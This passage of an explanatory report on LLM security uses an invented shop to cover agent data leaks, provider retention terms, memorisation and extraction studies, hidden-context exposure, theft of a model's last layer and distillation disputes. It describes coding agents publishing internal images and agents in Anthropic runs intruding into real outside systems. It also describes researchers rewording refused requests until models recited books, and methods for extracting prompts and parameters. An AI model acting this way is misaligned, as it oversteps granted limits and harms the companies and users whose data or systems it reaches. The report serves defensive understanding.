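Broad credentials explain how far an agent could get, but not why it tried. The password leak was so large because one file held credentials for several systems, and the screenshots became public because the developers' logins could create public repositories. Narrowing these permissions is a practical first step because a company can do it without knowing why a model made the attempt.

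### How to test the explanations

The shop could test its coding agent by repeatedly asking it to change the refund page and show reviewers the result. The page would contain invented customers, and the test software would block and record any attempt to publish an image. The shop could then change one condition at a time.

| Change | Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| State that internal images must stay inside the company | Attempts to publish mostly stop | The agent lacked the rule |
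| State the rule, and confirm that the agent can repeat it | Attempts continue | The agent pursues the task despite the rule |
| Provide an approved way to attach images | Attempts mostly stop | The agent published because it had no permitted way to finish |
| Remove permission to create public repositories | Attempts continue but fail | The credential determined the harm, but not the attempt |

It is essential to count attempted leaks as well as successful ones, because a reckless agent could otherwise look careful when a narrow credential had blocked its attempts. Such a comparison would also be stronger evidence than an agent's own explanation, which may not describe what led to the action.

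The shop should repeat the test in a different setting, since quirks of one artificial project may affect the result. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), two government institutes, did this when they tested how agents handle sensitive data and whether they distinguish internal from external audiences. The institutes agreed on the main features of the test but built separate environments to see whether the environment affected the findings.

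If agents published screenshots mainly because they couldn't attach them, new public uploads should have fallen after GitHub's change of 1 September among developers who installed the update. But Glow began warning organisations on 9 September, so its warnings could also have reduced uploads after the first eight days.

A test of the intrusions would have to distinguish agents that misunderstand the situation from agents that disregard the limits. Researchers could build a mock company, tell some agents clearly that it is real and outside the exercise, and compare them with agents that receive no such warning. If the warned agents stopped, a mistaken belief that they were in a simulation would be a good explanation for the Anthropic cases. If they continued, correcting the test configuration would remove the opportunity to intrude without changing the agents' tendency to do so.

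Anthropic's six affected runs are about one in 23,500 of those it reviewed. This rate doesn't measure how likely an agent is to break into a real system once it can reach one, because in many of the other runs the model may never have found or tried the connection. A better measure would be how often a model that reached an outside system stopped there.

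## How does confidential data leak from prompts, logs and training?

The coding assistant that read a project's password file sent the passwords to its AI provider. Employees disclose data in the same way when they paste confidential text into a chatbot. Samsung employees leaked proprietary data this way through ChatGPT in 2023, according to *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025). In such cases the provider has the data, but competitors and the public do not yet.

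### A contract paragraph after an employee pastes it

Suppose one of the shop's buyers pastes a paragraph of the Harwick contract into a public chatbot to get a plainer version. The paragraph includes the £9 credit for each cracked kettle.

1. Her browser sends the paragraph to the provider over an encrypted connection. If she uses another company's LLM application, that company receives it too and passes it on.
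2. The model reads the paragraph and writes a reply.
3. The provider stores the conversation so that she can return to it, and may keep a separate log to detect abuse.
4. The provider's staff may read the conversation, for example if an automatic check flags it.
5. The provider may add the conversation to the training data for a later model.

The shop may have breached its contract with Harwick at the first step, because many contracts forbid showing their terms to any third party. A rival shop would still need the stored conversation, or a later model that reproduces the paragraph, to find out about the £9.

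The shop's support assistant creates similar copies. A customer's message goes to the model provider, and the shop's software may log the message along with every order the assistant looked up. Mireshghallah and Li recommend reducing the data before it leaves the user's computer. The buyer could have replaced Harwick's name and the amount with placeholders and still got a plainer paragraph.

### What providers keep and train on

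Mireshghallah and Li compared the terms of four large providers in September 2025. The table covers ordinary consumer accounts.

| Provider | Training on conversations | How long the text can last |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, unless the user opts out | 30 days after opting out, otherwise 5 years |
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | Normally up to 30 days after deletion, longer for legal or security reasons |
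| Google (Gemini) | Yes on free accounts, with activity storage on by default for adults | 18 months by default, and up to 3 years if a human reviewer has seen it |
| xAI (Grok) | Yes, unless the user opts out | Permanently, once a model has trained on it |

These terms can change quickly. Anthropic had promised not to train on consumers' conversations without their permission, but reversed that policy in the month of the comparison, so a company choosing a provider in 2026 should read the current contract.

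Opting out of training does not prevent every use or retention of a user's conversations. If a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation even if the user has opted out, and Anthropic may keep it for up to ten years. Anthropic may also keep a prompt for up to two years if its safety classifiers flag it. Human reviewers at Google read some conversations, and Google does not delete those when the user deletes their activity.

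A business contract made more difference than a paid subscription. ChatGPT Plus, a paid plan, had the same training default as the free version, while OpenAI's enterprise customers were excluded from training by default. Some business customers can also arrange zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts. What happened to the buyer's paragraph could therefore differ greatly depending on whether she used a personal account or the company's.

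Courts can override these terms. In May 2025, a US federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve data from consumer ChatGPT accounts and from customers of its programming interface, including conversations that users had deleted. The order came from a lawsuit by the New York Times that did not involve most of those users. Enterprise customers with zero data retention were exempt. Not storing text protects it from such orders because the provider has no log to preserve.

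### Ordinary failures of custody

Stored conversations can leak through software faults that don't involve the model. In March 2023, a conventional software bug in ChatGPT exposed users' payment details, and training the model to withhold confidential information could not have prevented it.

A provider or an application developer could also leave a database of logs open to the internet. Anyone who found its address could search it for passwords or contracts without using the model. Requiring a login and restricting network access would prevent this, and deleting old logs would limit how much an intruder could read.

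Confidential data can also leak through stolen logins. Mireshghallah and Li note that more than 225,000 OpenAI credentials have appeared on criminal markets. Someone who buys a working login can read the conversations saved in that account. The account's owner may have forgotten pasting the Harwick paragraph months earlier, but it would still be in her history.

Users can also publish conversations by accident. A sharing feature typically creates a web page that anyone with the address can open. The user may think of it as a private message to a colleague, but a search engine can list the page if it finds the address and the site doesn't block indexing. In 2025, public links exposed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok. That total includes conversations whether or not they contained confidential data, and some users probably meant to publish theirs.

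A safer design would let only named people open the link, give it an expiry date and tell search engines not to list the page. The shop could also turn off sharing on its company accounts. None of these measures would help once somebody had copied the text elsewhere.

### How researchers measure memorisation

Training on the buyer's paragraph changes the model's weights but does not store the paragraph as a file. Memorisation means that a model retains training text closely enough that it can be reproduced. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce it.

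In 2021, Carlini and colleagues first showed that language models could repeat training text word for word, including personal information (recounted in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, 2026). In 2023, Nasr and colleagues used simple, repetitive prompts to extract training text from ChatGPT. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that the longest passage they extracted was slightly over 4,000 characters.

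The standard test takes 100 tokens of known training text. Researchers give the model the first 50 and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly. A single attempt gives a yes or no, but most applications add some randomness when they choose each token, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Researchers can instead calculate the probability of the exact ending by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

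p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Even if every token had a probability of 90 percent, p would be only about 0.5 percent. A high p for a long ending is therefore strong evidence of memorisation.

An attacker can try more than once. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) measures the risk by the number of attempts needed to extract a text with a chosen probability. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, at least one of n succeeds with probability

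1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt extracts the text with probability p = 0.01, an attacker who makes n = 300 independent attempts has about a 95 percent chance of getting it at least once. With p = 0.001, that chance falls to about 26 percent, and the attacker needs about 3,000 attempts to reach 95 percent. A test that tries each prompt once can therefore miss text that an attacker would probably get by repeating the prompt many times.

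Reproducing text doesn't always mean that the model memorised it. A model can repeat a sentence from its prompt even if the sentence wasn't in its training data, and short phrases are easy to predict. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) propose comparing training text with similar text that the model could not have seen, such as Wikipedia entries written later. When they asked the model OLMo 2 32B for endings of only 10 tokens, it reproduced the unseen text about 24 percent as often as the training text, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary prediction.

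The same comparison can reveal memorised text that nobody could extract this way. For passages from books in Llama 3.1 70B, it set thresholds as low as 10⁻²⁷. A probability far above that can still be much too small for an attacker to obtain the passage in any feasible number of attempts. The paper therefore calls text "extractable" only if it passes the comparison and an attacker would almost certainly obtain it within a realistic number of queries.

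### Whole books from open models

Books are useful for studying memorisation because researchers can compare a model's output with the published text. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers used for training. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, giving the model 50 tokens and calculating the probability that it would produce the book's next 50.

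Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised far more of a few. The table shows the share of each book made up of passages that this model would reproduce with at least the stated probability per attempt.

| Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |

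The team then obtained a nearly perfect copy of the whole Harry Potter book by prompting the model with the book's first few words. Yet the same model had memorised only about 0.6 percent of passages sampled across Books3. A low average therefore does not rule out that a model has memorised a particular document in full.

The method found almost nothing in books published after the model's training ended, apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the results. However, the prompts included real text from each book, and a rival shop that has never seen the Harwick contract wouldn't have 50 tokens of it to put in a prompt.

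### Whole books from commercial models

Commercial services add safety training and output filters, so results from open models may not apply to them. Ahmed and colleagues tested four services in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short opening from a book and asked it to continue. If it did, they repeatedly asked for more and compared the output with the original. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and appeared in the same order.

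| Model | Share of the first Harry Potter book recovered | Cost of continuing | Refused the opening request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | Yes |

When a model refused, the researchers automatically reworded the request until it complied. This took 258 versions for Claude and 5,179 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 then stopped at the end of the first chapter, but restarting from later chapters showed that a refusal doesn't prove the model lacks the text.

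The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table does not rank them. They also chose books that an open model was known to have memorised. Most of their attempts on books in copyright recovered no more than 10 percent. They could not extract a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training had ended. The providers have since released new models, which may behave differently.

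The experiments nevertheless show that a model may refuse to recite text that it is able to recite. The popularity of these books also limits what the experiments imply about private data. Many copies of a famous novel, and quotations from it, circulate online, and models are more likely to memorise repeated text. A paragraph that one buyer pasted once is much less likely to be recoverable after training.

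### When further training brings old text back

Companies often adapt a model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller collection of examples. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. They then gave the models summaries of books that weren't in the fine-tuning data. The paper reports that the models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of some books. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone made the models reproduce text by other authors.

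Those percentages are seriously disputed. They combine all matches of at least five words, anywhere in the book, from 100 outputs per excerpt. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that five words are too few to rule out coincidence, when researchers usually require about 37. The summaries also supplied names, events and some of the original wording, so a capable model could rebuild a short phrase without having memorised it.

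Cooper also criticised the paper for not breaking down the matches by length. One version of the paper does include a breakdown, and it largely supports his objection. In the tests on authors outside the fine-tuning data, 76.6 percent of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6 percent were in runs of 50 or more. Average coverage was 48.54 percent, so the long runs made up roughly 3 percent of a typical book. Some books had a much larger share. For GPT-4o, for example, runs of 50 or more words covered 68.9 percent of *Coraline*.

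That version also compares the test books with outputs written for unrelated books, which helps rule out coincidental matches. It doesn't account for words that the summary supplied. Running the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained would test for both problems.

Cooper accepts that the longest passages, the longest of which exceeded 460 words, are real extraction. The narrower conclusion that fine-tuning can bring back text from a model's earlier training is therefore sound. He estimates that the GPT-4o outputs alone cost about $11,500, and says a reader would need the original book to put the fragments in order. Cooper also co-authored the other book studies described here, so his standard for what counts as extraction has shaped much of this evidence.

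Safety training may hide memorised text without removing it. A provider that lets customers fine-tune its models therefore has to check what each fine-tuned model will reproduce, even if the customer's training examples are harmless.

### Internal documents in a fine-tuned model

The shop could fine-tune a model on its own contracts, tickets and policies so that the assistant uses the right terms. However, the files' access lists don't restrict what the model learns from them. Search software can withhold the Harwick contract from a clerk by leaving that passage out of the results. Fine-tuning on the contract changes weights that the model uses for everyone, and no separate part of the model corresponds to the contract.

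Bhatt and colleagues point out that a fine-tuned model can disclose a pay policy or business plan in its own words, for example to an employee using it to draft an ordinary email. Their access rule therefore requires everyone who uses the model to have permission to read all its training files.

If the shop used all its documents, hardly anyone would qualify. Suppose it has eight clerks and two buyers, and is choosing which documents to use from the contract, the returns policy, the old ticket and the kettle manual.

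| Who will use the model | Documents it may learn from | Users × documents |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks | Policy, ticket, manual | 24 |
| Buyers | Contract, policy, manual | 6 |
| Both groups | Policy, manual | 20 |

Bhatt and colleagues treat this as a graph problem. They draw a line between each person and each document that person is allowed to read, then look for a group of people and a group of documents where every person is linked to every document. The clerks' model is the best choice by number of lines. But it would not help a buyer with a question about Harwick, so the shop might prefer to use two models or to keep the contract in a searchable index.

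Finding the largest such group exactly can take too long in a big company. A faster method starts with each distinct access list, collects the documents that everyone on it may read, and adds anyone else who may read all of them. Copilot Tuning uses a version of this method.

The rule is harder to follow when permissions change. If the shop later closes the returns policy to buyers, it can immediately remove the policy from their search results, but not from a model already trained on it. The shop then has to stop buyers from using that model or train a new one without the policy.

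Publishing a censored version of the training documents can also help outsiders recover the censored text. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* studies diffusion language models, which can fill gaps in the middle of a text instead of only continuing it. If the shop trained such a model on the full contract and then released the contract with the £9 blacked out, an outsider could give the model the surrounding words, which the rival shop didn't have, and ask it to fill the gap.

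### Deduplication, differential privacy and output filters

Developers can reduce memorisation before, during or after training.

| Measure | What it does | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | Removes repeated passages before training | A secret that appears once, or in several different wordings |
| Differential privacy | Limits the influence of each training record | A fact that many records share |
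| Output filter | Blocks replies that match protected text or a pattern | Paraphrases, and facts with no recognisable pattern |

Deduplication is the easiest measure to justify, because models memorise repeated text more easily and the extra copies often add little. The model can still memorise the remaining copy. The shop should also remove customers' names and card numbers before training, but a program that looks for personal details would probably miss the £9 credit.

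Differential privacy provides a mathematical limit. Let D and D′ be two training collections that differ in one record, M the training procedure, and S any set of possible resulting models. In the simplest definition, M has to satisfy

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Developers usually make training differentially private by limiting how far each record can change the model's weights and adding random noise. A smaller value of the privacy parameter ε gives stronger privacy. With ε = 0.5, including one email in the training data can make any outcome at most 1.65 times as likely.

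Suppose twenty of the shop's emails mention Harwick's credit. The guarantee for all twenty together uses 20 × 0.5 = 10 in place of ε, so the outcome could become up to about 22,000 times as likely. The actual increase may be smaller, but a limit this high is too weak to reassure Harwick. Bhatt and colleagues argue that protecting such groups of records would require so much noise that the model would lose its value. They also say that developers often have to accept a large ε even for single records. They argue both points without measuring the loss in their own product.

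An output filter checks the text of a reply, not its source. It might detect a card number, but it cannot determine whether "the supplier pays £9" comes from a public advertisement or from a contract the user isn't allowed to read. Filters that look for copied wording also miss paraphrases, as the document-search tests showed. Filters on the commercial services blocked some of Ahmed and colleagues' requests, but the researchers got past them by changing how they asked for the text and how much they requested at a time.

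These measures can be combined, and there may be no better option for public training data. The shop can protect its own confidential files more reliably by leaving them out of training unless every user is allowed to read them.

### Does verbatim extraction overstate the privacy risk?

Experiments that extract training data from language models overstate the risk to confidential data in some ways. Many of the extracted passages are already public, and the most successful experiments used famous books. The researchers often knew the text they were looking for and included part of it in their prompts. An outsider without the original may be unable to tell whether the model has memorised a contract or invented it.

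Mireshghallah and Li argue that research concentrates too heavily on memorisation. Of the 1,322 privacy papers they examined from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, about 92 percent dealt with training data or with cryptographic protection of conversations. Fewer than 8 percent dealt with leaks through agents, guesses about personal characteristics, or the gathering of scattered public facts. These figures don't measure how much harm each kind of leak causes. In one of their examples, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's pet cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. Some services use such details to verify people who have forgotten their passwords. The model didn't need to have memorised anything, because it could search for the page.

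Counting only exact matches can also understate the risk, because a contract reproduced with two words changed can reveal as much as an exact copy. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found that 1.42 percent of tested Wikipedia passages were extractable word for word from OLMo 2 32B, and 2.57 percent when small differences were allowed. For some passages, allowing these differences raised the measured probability of extraction from zero to more than 85 percent.

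Researchers need a long match between a model's output and a text to prove that the model memorised it, but leaking a password or a £9 credit can do harm even though each is only a few characters long. Accepting shorter matches would catch more secrets, but it would also include more matches that occur by chance.

The shop could adapt the matched comparison to handle this. Before fine-tuning a model on 20 supplier contracts, it would set aside 20 similar ones. After training, it would ask the model for the credit in each of the 40 contracts, using several wordings, and count any answer that gave the correct amount, however it was phrased. If the model gave 12 correct amounts for the contracts it had trained on and 2 for the others, guessing would be unlikely to explain the difference.

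## Can hidden instructions and the model itself be copied?

Although the shop can leave a contract out of the training data, its system instructions have to be in the context window for the model to follow them. Anyone who gets the assistant to repeat them can read rules that the developers never meant to publish. A competitor may also want to copy the model itself.

### What hidden context contains

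SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* defines hidden context as including system instructions, retrieved policy text, and tool names, descriptions and parameters. Some developers also put passwords or keys there. In the shop, the refund tool's description gives its name and arguments, and perhaps a note that refunds above £100 need a clerk.

The model can copy, translate or summarise its hidden instructions like any other text in its context window. Telling it to keep them secret makes this less likely but does not prevent it.

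An attacker can also work out a rule that the model never outputs. Suppose the instructions say that refund claims under £20 don't need a photograph. A customer who claims £19 and later £21 can guess the limit by comparing the assistant's responses.

### From embarrassment to a stolen key

The harm depends on what the developers put in the hidden context and how much they rely on its staying hidden.

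| Hidden text | What a stranger gains | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|
| Never mention competitors | An amusing screenshot | Embarrassment |
| Claims under £20 need no photograph | A reason to claim £19 | Small losses on many claims |
| The refund tool's name and arguments | Details to use in a hostile ticket | Depends on the checks on each call |
| Anyone who gives a staff code gets a manager's refund limit | The manager's limit | Unauthorised refunds |
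| The payment provider's key | The ability to issue refunds from any computer | Theft, until the shop cancels the key |

In a SecureFlag example similar to the staff code, a support chatbot's instructions send customers with a certain tier code to a premium agent. An attacker who extracts the code can pose as one of those customers. If the software instead determined each customer's tier from their login, the code would not help the attacker.

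A leaked key is more urgent. The shop has to cancel it, because rewording the instructions would not stop it from working. The shop also has to keep the replacement key out of the context window.

### Why OWASP renamed the risk

OWASP ranked system prompt leakage seventh in its 2025 list. In August 2026, it renamed the entry hidden context exposure and moved it to eighth. Invicti explains that the old name suggested a narrow problem in which an attacker learns only the instructions. The new entry also covers tool descriptions, retrieved policy text and anything else in the context window that the user isn't shown.

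OWASP treats the exposure of hidden context mainly as something that makes other attacks worse. Tool names and parameters, for example, help an attacker write a more precise injection. Its severity scale runs from informational to critical, the rating for exposed text that leads to remote code execution or large-scale data theft. OWASP advises developers to assume that attackers can discover hidden context and to treat nothing in it as secret.

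By that advice, a leaked prompt should be harmless if it holds no secret and enforces no permission. SecureFlag similarly argues that the real risk lies in the security lapses a prompt reveals, not in its wording. The shop could test this by asking whether it could publish its prompt without changing any software. If it couldn't, the software needs repair even if nobody has extracted the prompt.

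Leaked instructions can still do a little harm. If they list the assistant's tools, they save an attacker some guesswork, even when every tool call has a proper check. They can also be worth money, since the shop may have spent months testing them and a rival could paste them into its own assistant in a minute.

The shop can reduce this exposure by giving the model only the tools each task needs and leaving authorisation rules out of the tool descriptions. It could also move the £20 rule into the software, which would send the model only a yes or no on whether a claim needs a photograph. Customers could still work out the limit by submitting several claims, but a clerk might notice.

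### How output scores reveal part of a model

A rival with the shop's instructions still has to rent or build a model to follow them. Copying a model's parameters (weights) would let the rival run the same model. Copying a model's behaviour means training a different model to give similar answers. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that OWASP dropped model theft from its list in 2025, perhaps because most companies that build LLM applications rent their models.

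Providers keep the parameters of their commercial models on their own servers, but the models' outputs can reveal some of them. Before it chooses a token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. It reduces the text so far to a list of numbers called the hidden vector, and its last layer multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix W:

scores = W × hidden vector

If the vocabulary has l tokens and the hidden vector has h numbers, W has l rows and h columns. Usually l is much larger than h. In LLaMA 7B, an open-weight model, l is 32,000 and h is 4,096.

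Suppose a toy model has four tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers, a and b. Its matrix produces the scores a, b, a + b and 2a − b.

| Prompt | Hidden vector | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| B | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| C | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

An attacker sees the scores but not the hidden vectors. The scores for prompt C are twice those for A plus those for B. The scores for any further prompt will also be some combination of A's and B's, so the table of scores has rank 2 however many prompts the attacker adds. This reveals that the hidden vector has two numbers.

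In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) applied this to real models. Computers round their results, so real scores never combine exactly. The researchers therefore looked for the point after which further prompts contributed almost nothing except rounding error. Their estimate of the hidden vector's length was off by at most one for five of the six open models they tested. For Pythia 1.4B, they got 2,047 instead of 2,048. The exception was GPT-2 Small, where they found 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

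An attacker can also recover W from the same scores, but only up to a transformation. For example, doubling every number in W and halving every hidden vector would give identical scores, so no amount of querying could distinguish the two versions.

No commercial service that the researchers knew of returned every token's score. OpenAI's service showed probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, a feature called logit bias. The researchers used this feature to bring different tokens into the top five, which let them recover the remaining scores a few at a time.

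| OpenAI model | Size of hidden vector | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI approved the experiment in advance and confirmed the sizes, but asked the researchers not to publish the GPT-3.5 sizes. The researchers did not extract the GPT-3.5 matrices, and they deleted the data they did extract. Finlayson and colleagues independently discovered the same weakness.

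OpenAI and Google then changed their services to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. One defence Carlini and colleagues suggest is to refuse any request that combines logit bias with visible probabilities. This makes the attack about ten times as expensive but doesn't stop it, because an attacker can still infer scores from which token the model chooses. Removing logit bias would block all published versions of the attack, but developers also use it legitimately, for example to restrict the form of an answer.

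The stolen layer, W, is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B it has about 131 million parameters, roughly 2 percent of the total, and it can't answer a question by itself. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer, and no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer. The result matters because it disproved the assumption that a provider could sell access to a model without revealing any of its exact parameters.

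### Training on another model's answers

A competitor can benefit from a model without having its parameters. In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model, keeps the useful answers and trains a weaker "student" model to produce similar ones. The student can be much smaller than the teacher and have a different internal structure.

The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation from November 2026, describes an early example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. They translated the answers with another OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They needed OpenAI's service only to create the examples, which they could then reuse as often as they liked.

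Distillation can transfer selected skills, but not everything a leading model can do, and the student model's developer still needs computing power to train it. Developers often distil their own large models into cheaper ones, which is uncontroversial, but distilling someone else's model is disputed.

### Anthropic's accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. In September, it published larger figures, which appear in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) and The Free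 Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*.

| Accusation made | Developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 |
| February | Moonshot AI | Not given | Over 3.4 million |
| February | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million |
| June | Alibaba | April to June | Nearly 29 million |
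| September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| September | Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |

The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so their totals can't be added together. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a student model learned. One exchange might be a single line and another a long program, and the Shanghai researchers started from only about 5,000 answers.

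Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from internet addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure, and that others in the industry corroborated some cases. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These are plausible signs of deliberate collection, but the February post doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

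Counting is also difficult because the laboratories allegedly bought access from resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. A single request can look ordinary, so Anthropic searches for thousands of similar requests across coordinated accounts. It has also tightened its checks on new accounts and is developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training.

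One of the September accusations is also about confidential data. Anthropic claims that Moonshot passed nearly 300,000 requests from users of its Kimi chatbot to Claude over ten days, presented Claude's replies as Kimi's, and used them for training. Similar traffic through DeepSeek contained working credentials for a Russian government database. If the claim is correct, even users who had read their chatbot's terms could not have known that another company was receiving their text.

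### Replies and independent evidence

Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. China's Commerce Ministry said accusations of industrial-scale distillation had "no factual or legal basis".

In June, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called distillation a widely used technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". In its September report, Anthropic accused SenseTime of training on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors.

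Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute too, because cheaper rivals could undercut it as it prepares to sell shares to the public. It also argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards against misuse, and that distillation weakens US limits on chip exports. These arguments may be sound, but they aren't evidence of who operated the accounts.

The US government supports the accusations. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory. According to CyberScoop, it names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. The agencies don't compete with Anthropic, but the US government is in a technological contest with China and may have relied partly on the American companies'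 own data.

More independent evidence comes from Reuters, which reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents and found that distillation of American models had spread from research into industry. Alibaba researchers wrote in 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create training material for smaller Qwen models.

The documents confirm the practice, but they don't confirm Anthropic's totals or the fraudulent accounts, and the examples Reuters describes involve OpenAI's models, not Claude. Accounts differ on how much the practice helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

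### Theft, breach of terms or competition?

Lichtenberg (2026) describes the dispute as being about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. That line depends on the act in question.

| Act | Most defensible description |
|---|---|
| Distilling one's own model, or another with permission | Ordinary development |
| Using a paid account to train a rival model when the terms forbid it | Breach of terms |
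| Opening accounts under false identities to get around a ban | Breach of terms and deception |
| Breaking into a server and copying the parameters | Theft |

Anthropic's accusations mostly concern false accounts and forbidden training. Both Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Breach of terms is therefore the easiest claim to support if the attribution is right. That claim may be harder to make against a company that bought transcripts from a vendor, because the company may never have accepted Anthropic's terms.

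US officials often call distillation theft, but their more careful statements are conditional. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for distillation campaigns that "cross the line into IP theft", which implies that some don't. Chinese officials told their US counterparts in July that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting where it amounted to IP theft, but they made no concrete commitments.

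Legal labels may have little practical effect on companies in another country. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the US government's plan will worry Chinese laboratories.

### Why secrecy requires effort

Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it. In both the United States and the European Union, the owner must have made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Without visible precautions, other people couldn't tell which information they were free to use. The efforts don't have to be perfect, so a company that locks up its designs can still sue a burglar who steals them. But the law generally allows a competitor to discover the same information independently, or by studying a product it obtained lawfully, unless a contract forbids this.

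A provider's parameters fit this description well if it keeps them on guarded servers and limits which employees can copy them. Ordinary answers fit it poorly because the provider sends them to anyone who pays, although restrictive terms and account checks help show that it tried to protect them. The provider has a better case for the model's reasoning when it deliberately hides that reasoning from users. Anthropic says Moonshot tried to reconstruct such hidden reasoning.

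The shop has a weaker claim to secrecy for its system instructions than for the parameters, because a public assistant might repeat the instructions to any visitor. OWASP now advises developers to assume that visitors can discover hidden context, so a company that relied on the model not to reveal its instructions might struggle to show that it had made a reasonable effort to keep them secret. The same problem would arise if a developer pasted Harwick's £9 credit into the instructions to help the assistant handle cracked kettles. The figure is harder to steal from a folder that only buyers can open, and Harwick can more easily show that it was a secret if it is kept there.

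## How often do these harms occur, and which are most serious?

Moving Harwick's £9 credit to a protected folder takes a few minutes, but adding a check to every tool call could take weeks. A shop with two or three developers has to decide what to fix first. The best-known guide is OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, and its 2026 edition is the first to use incident records as well as expert opinion.

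### How OWASP made its 2026 list

OWASP gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that his team built classifiers to process the records and found enough detail to sort 6,639 of them. The other 14 percent did not affect the ranking.

Hundreds of practitioners also voted on which risks matter most. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the vote carried 75 percent of the weight and the incident data 25 percent. The project's leaders did not want one noisy year of data to overturn the judgement of people who work on these systems.

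An invented scale shows how strongly these weights favour the vote. Suppose voters and the incident record each give a risk between 0 and 10 points:

score = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents

A risk with 10 points from the voters and none from the incidents would score 7.5. A risk with 10 points from the incidents would need more than 6.7 from the voters to outscore it.

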